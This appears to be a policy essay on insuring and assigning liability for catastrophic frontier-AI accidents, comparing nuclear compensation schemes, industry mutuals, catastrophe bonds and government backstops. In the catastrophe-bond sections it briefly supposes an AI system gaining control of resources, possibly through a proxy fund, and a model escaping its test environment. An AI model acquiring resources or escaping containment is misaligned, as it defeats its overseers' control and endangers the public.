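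Europe commits public money to nuclear accidents in advance. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes three layers of compensation under the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together. The total is much smaller than the American one, but taxpayers know the size of their commitment beforehand.

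### Limited, strict and exclusive liability for AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) adapts the nuclear rules to frontier AI. His rules would apply to a "Critical AI Occurrence", meaning an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define these events by their cost, the technical failure involved, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or what they damage (such as a power grid). Developers would have to insure against these events and would face strict, exclusive and limited liability for them.

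Exclusive liability means that victims can sue only the developer, even if a business customer contributed to the harm. Insurers could then commit their capital to the developer's policy without holding some back for claims against its customers over the same event. But a customer who switched off the model's safeguards would owe the victims nothing. Trout responds that customers can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous. Trout and colleagues also point out that exclusive liability usually governs only whom the victims may sue, so the law could still let the developer recover money from a reckless customer.

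The cap is harder to defend. Trout argues that a company's assets already limit what it can pay, so victims gain if the law sets a higher limit and requires insurance up to it. He suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers scale back their activity rather than take more care. But the largest specialist AI policies on sale in late 2026 paid $50 million, a four-thousandth of that. If a legislature lowered the cap to something insurers could supply, say $2 billion, it would excuse a developer with $50 billion in assets from up to $48 billion that it could have paid. According to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*, some people in government and the industry oppose any liability shield because exposure to lawsuits is what makes developers manage risk. That objection applies mainly to a cap below a developer's assets, since a cap above them removes very little deterrence.

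### How far AI resembles nuclear power

In both nuclear power and frontier AI, a few companies could cause rare, enormous accidents that mostly hurt strangers, and insurers at first had almost no past losses to learn from. American insurers were willing to cover nuclear plants only by pooling their capital. Their ordinary policies exclude nuclear accidents because the Price-Anderson scheme covers them. A similar scheme for AI could reduce the harm done as more policies exclude AI losses.

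The shared layer would be harder to copy. Raising $15 billion from five frontier developers would take $3 billion from each, about 19 times what the owner of one reactor owes. The developers might also be unable to pay. Other nuclear plants can usually keep selling electricity after an accident, but customers and investors might abandon all the AI developers at once after a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading AI-related companies account for roughly three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since the launch of ChatGPT, so such a collapse could hurt the government's finances too.

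A nuclear utility also has a reason to be careful apart from liability, because a meltdown would destroy a reactor worth billions. An AI developer has less of this incentive because it keeps its model after an accident, unless a regulator stops the developer from using it.

Inspectors can measure a release of radiation, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident and how much cover each level of severity needs. Insuring AI would also cost far more than insuring nuclear sites. The average nuclear site paid about $1.5 million in 2025 for its $500 million of liability insurance, or 0.3 per cent of the limit. Insurers might charge a frontier developer 6 to 10 per cent, or $30 million to $50 million a year for the same limit.

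### Four ways to pay for a larger loss

| Source of money | Who pays | When | Whether a developer's own share depends on its conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry mutual | The developers that own it | Premiums before a loss, and perhaps further payments after it | Yes, if inspections affect premiums |
| Shared residual liability | The other frontier developers | After a loss | Partly, depending on when rivals start to pay and how the law divides the bill |
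| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | They deposit money in advance and lose it after a defined event | Yes, if the rate each developer pays depends on its safety |
| Government backstop | Taxpayers | After a loss | Only if the government charges risk-based fees or recovers its money |

**Industry mutual.** *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that the threat of forced joint cover by ordinary insurers would push developers to form a mutual. A mutual would cost them much less because it has no outside shareholders and returns any surplus to its members. It could also borrow engineers from the developers, as nuclear bodies have done.

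With only five members, though, a mutual does little to spread a loss. Suppose each developer has paid in $100 million and the mutual has promised $2 billion of cover. After a $2 billion accident the fund is $1.5 billion short, and each member has to pay another $300 million. The mutual could buy reinsurance, but Trout and colleagues don't expect traditional insurers to supply most of the money.

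**Shared residual liability.** Friedman proposes making rivals pay the damages a bankrupt developer owes. He models the plan on the state associations that protect insurance customers. When an insurer goes bankrupt, the other insurers in the state pay its customers' claims.

In the simplest version, the developer at fault has to spend everything it has before its rivals pay anything, so it keeps as much reason to be careful as it has now. Friedman worries that this could destroy a company on the verge of a safety breakthrough, or let a less scrupulous competitor buy its staff and technology. He therefore considers making rivals pay earlier, such as after any judgment above a fixed sum, and treating their money as a loan that the developer must repay. The government could also withhold grants and legal safe harbours from a developer that needed the money. Friedman acknowledges that none of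 this works unless courts find developers liable.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. Reti and Weil propose a version for AI in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026). Suppose five developers want $400 million of cover between them. They set up a separate company, which sells $400 million of bonds and keeps the money in safe assets. The developers pay the investors 12 per cent a year, or $48 million. If the bond's term ends without a catastrophe, the investors get their $400 million back. If a catastrophe happens, they lose some or all of it, and that money goes towards the damages. Because the money is set aside in advance, a crash in AI companies' shares would not reduce it.

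Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2 per cent of their money a year. Because that estimate is so uncertain, investors would want to be paid the 2 per cent plus another four to six times as much, so cover would cost 10 to 14 per cent of the insured amount each year. At that rate, five developers each paying about $10 million a year could together buy $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, particularly if regulators required developers to take part.

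Part of each developer's rate would depend on an independent index of its safety practices. This incentive would be weak at the initial size. A developer with $100 million of cover would save $4 million a year by cutting its rate from 14 to 10 per cent, which is about as much revenue as Anthropic took in per hour in the first half of 2026.

The rate on the bonds might be more useful as a warning to regulators. Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026), in *AI Risk Bonds*, also want yields to rise with the danger of a developer's systems. If investors want five times their expected loss on top of the loss itself, a rise from 12 to 18 per cent means they now expect to lose 3 per cent a year instead of 2. But the rate would also reach 18 per cent if they still expected to lose 2 per cent and now wanted eight times that on top. They might want more because they would lose money on the bonds just as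 their AI shares fell. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could offset this by betting against technology shares. They also say that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the danger might be greater than developers and regulators had assumed. But investors might equally refuse because they couldn't understand the bonds.

A bond also has to define the event that makes investors lose their money. A court judgment would be accurate, but victims might wait years for it. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would allow faster payment. A reader commenting on the AI Frontiers article asked what would happen if those resources were in a fund held in the name of someone acting for the AI. Another option is to pay when AI losses across the industry pass a set total. Nobody would then have to prove which developer was responsible,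 but a careless developer would share the consequences with the others. Reti and Weil suggest that a technical failure could move the money into escrow until a court confirmed liability. This would secure the money early, but victims would still have to wait for the court's decision.

Investors will also know less than the developer. A developer that has just seen a model escape its test environment has an incentive to sell bonds before anyone else finds out. Investors who suspect this will demand a higher rate from every developer, which leads to the same adverse selection that insurers face. Reti and Weil would require outside audits and public disclosure of risk measures. This should help, although developers could not safely publish everything that matters about a model's hacking or weapons abilities. Trout and colleagues conclude that bonds cannot replace standards, audits and underwriting.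 They estimate that catastrophe bonds make up about 0.5 per cent of the cyber insurance market, partly because setting aside the full payout in advance is expensive.

### A government backstop

Some industry officials have asked for a federal backstop for AI liability, according to Hindustan Times. Taxpayers would probably help the victims of a large enough catastrophe even if no law had promised it. Trout and colleagues argue that promising help in advance at least lets the government ask for something in return, such as security measures, disclosure or fees.

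After the September 2001 attacks, the federal government agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism. Trout and colleagues call that programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it created moral hazard. The nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest net income. But the fees that nuclear operators paid for government protection depended on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could lower them only by choosing a smaller plant. The federal oil-spill fund has the same weakness, because it charges a fixed tax per barrel, however carefully the company handles its oil.

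In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes a risk-based fee that developers would pay before each large training run. If experts thought a run had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the fee would be $1 billion. A safety measure that halved the chance would save the developer $500 million, so it would buy the $200 million measure that liability alone gave it too little reason to buy. The fee would work even for a catastrophe that left nobody to sue, because the developer would have paid already. Some of the money would fund safety research, with larger public contributions for projects that several developers had chosen to support.

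The chance of such a loss is hard to estimate. Trout would survey experts every year, including the developers, and reward answers that turned out to be more common than the respondents had predicted. In theory, honest answers then earn the most, provided that most other respondents are honest. A developer would still want to understate its own risk, so Trout would have independent experts far outnumber developers, and might ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. The developer could still gain by exaggerating its rivals' risk.

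The wording of the survey questions also matters. Trout's sample question asks how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of computing power. If the answer set the fee, two developers using the same amount would pay the same, even if one had much better safeguards. The fee would reward better safeguards only if the survey asked about each developer's safeguards.

### A $20 billion loss

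Suppose one of five developers causes $20 billion of damage, and courts hold it fully liable. Private insurance pays the first $0.5 billion, the five developers share the next $10 billion equally, and the public pays the remaining $9.5 billion. The developer at fault pays $2 billion, a tenth of the loss, and its four rivals pay $8 billion between them. Two billion dollars is about three weeks of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

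| Rule | Developer at fault | Four rivals together | Private insurers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $2 billion | $8 billion | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Developer at fault rated three times as risky as each rival | $4.3 billion | $5.7 billion | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Rivals lend their shares and get them back | $10 billion | Nothing in the end | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion |
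| Developer at fault first pays all it has, $12 billion | $12 billion | $7.5 billion | $0.5 billion | Nothing |

Risk-based shares roughly double what the developer at fault pays, but only if someone rated that developer as dangerous before the accident. Friedman's measures of risk mostly track size, so they might lower its payment instead. For example, a small, careless developer with a tenth of the industry's computing power would owe only $1 billion. Repayment doesn't require anyone to predict which developer will cause an accident, but the developer has to survive to repay.

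If better containment had limited the damage to $15 billion, the developer at fault would still have paid the same amount under each of the four rules, because the saving would have gone to the public or to rival developers. It would gain from limiting so large a loss only if the government also recovered its $9.5 billion from the developer. The developer would then owe $19.5 billion in total, and containment would save it $5 billion. A company with $12 billion could not pay $19.5 billion at once, but it might be able to pay over 20 years.

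### Whether rivals would police one another

*Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) argues that companies that must pay for each other's catastrophes will watch each other and share safety tools. These companies are also better placed than most officials to recognise a dangerous practice. Large US law firms have formed mutual insurers even though they compete for clients and can buy ordinary professional insurance.

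Nuclear power provides the best evidence that this can work. After Three Mile Island, the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. Utilities that belong to the industry's mutual insurer must join it. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and two top executives lost their jobs. But the institute had access to the plants and a regulator's backing, and most utilities at the time sold electricity in separate territories. AI developers compete directly and have secrets to protect, so inspectors would probably have to work for the mutual rather than for a rival developer.

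Free-riding is another obstacle. Suppose each developer has a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing the $20 billion loss, and the five share the middle layer equally. An inspection programme costing $25 million a year would halve one developer's chance. Each of its rivals would save an average of $10 million a year, so none of them would pay for the programme alone, even though the four together would save $40 million. A mutual could solve this by charging each of its five members $5 million a year.

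Joint exposure can also give rivals a reason to protect a careless developer. After an accident, if the evidence is unclear, each rival saves $2 billion if the victims lose in court. Rivals might therefore discourage a frank investigation or help pay for the defence. A mutual should have to give its inspection reports to the regulator as it receives them, before anyone knows which will matter in a lawsuit.

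Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements between developers would be legal under competition law, but he would add an explicit exemption to remove doubt. The exemption would need careful drafting, because developers could also use such agreements to limit competition. If all five developers agreed to wait 90 days before releasing new models, they might be slowing a dangerous race or keeping prices high for their old models. They could also set safety requirements that a new competitor could not afford. A regulator could approve each agreement in advance and publish it, and the exemption should never cover prices.

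The Congressional Research Service (2018) reports that critics have long called the Price-Anderson Act an unjustified subsidy that distorts energy markets. Supporters reply that it guarantees compensation that victims might not get, or might get later, through ordinary lawsuits. Both can be true, and the public layer of the AI tower would also be a subsidy if developers got it free. If the $20 billion loss has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the public's promise to pay $9.5 billion costs taxpayers an average of $95 million a year for each developer. Investors who wanted the returns that Reti and Weil assume would charge $475 million to $665 million a year for the same promise. A flat yearly fee of $95 million per developer would cover the government's average cost, but a developer would have a reason to become safer only if doing so lowered its own fee.
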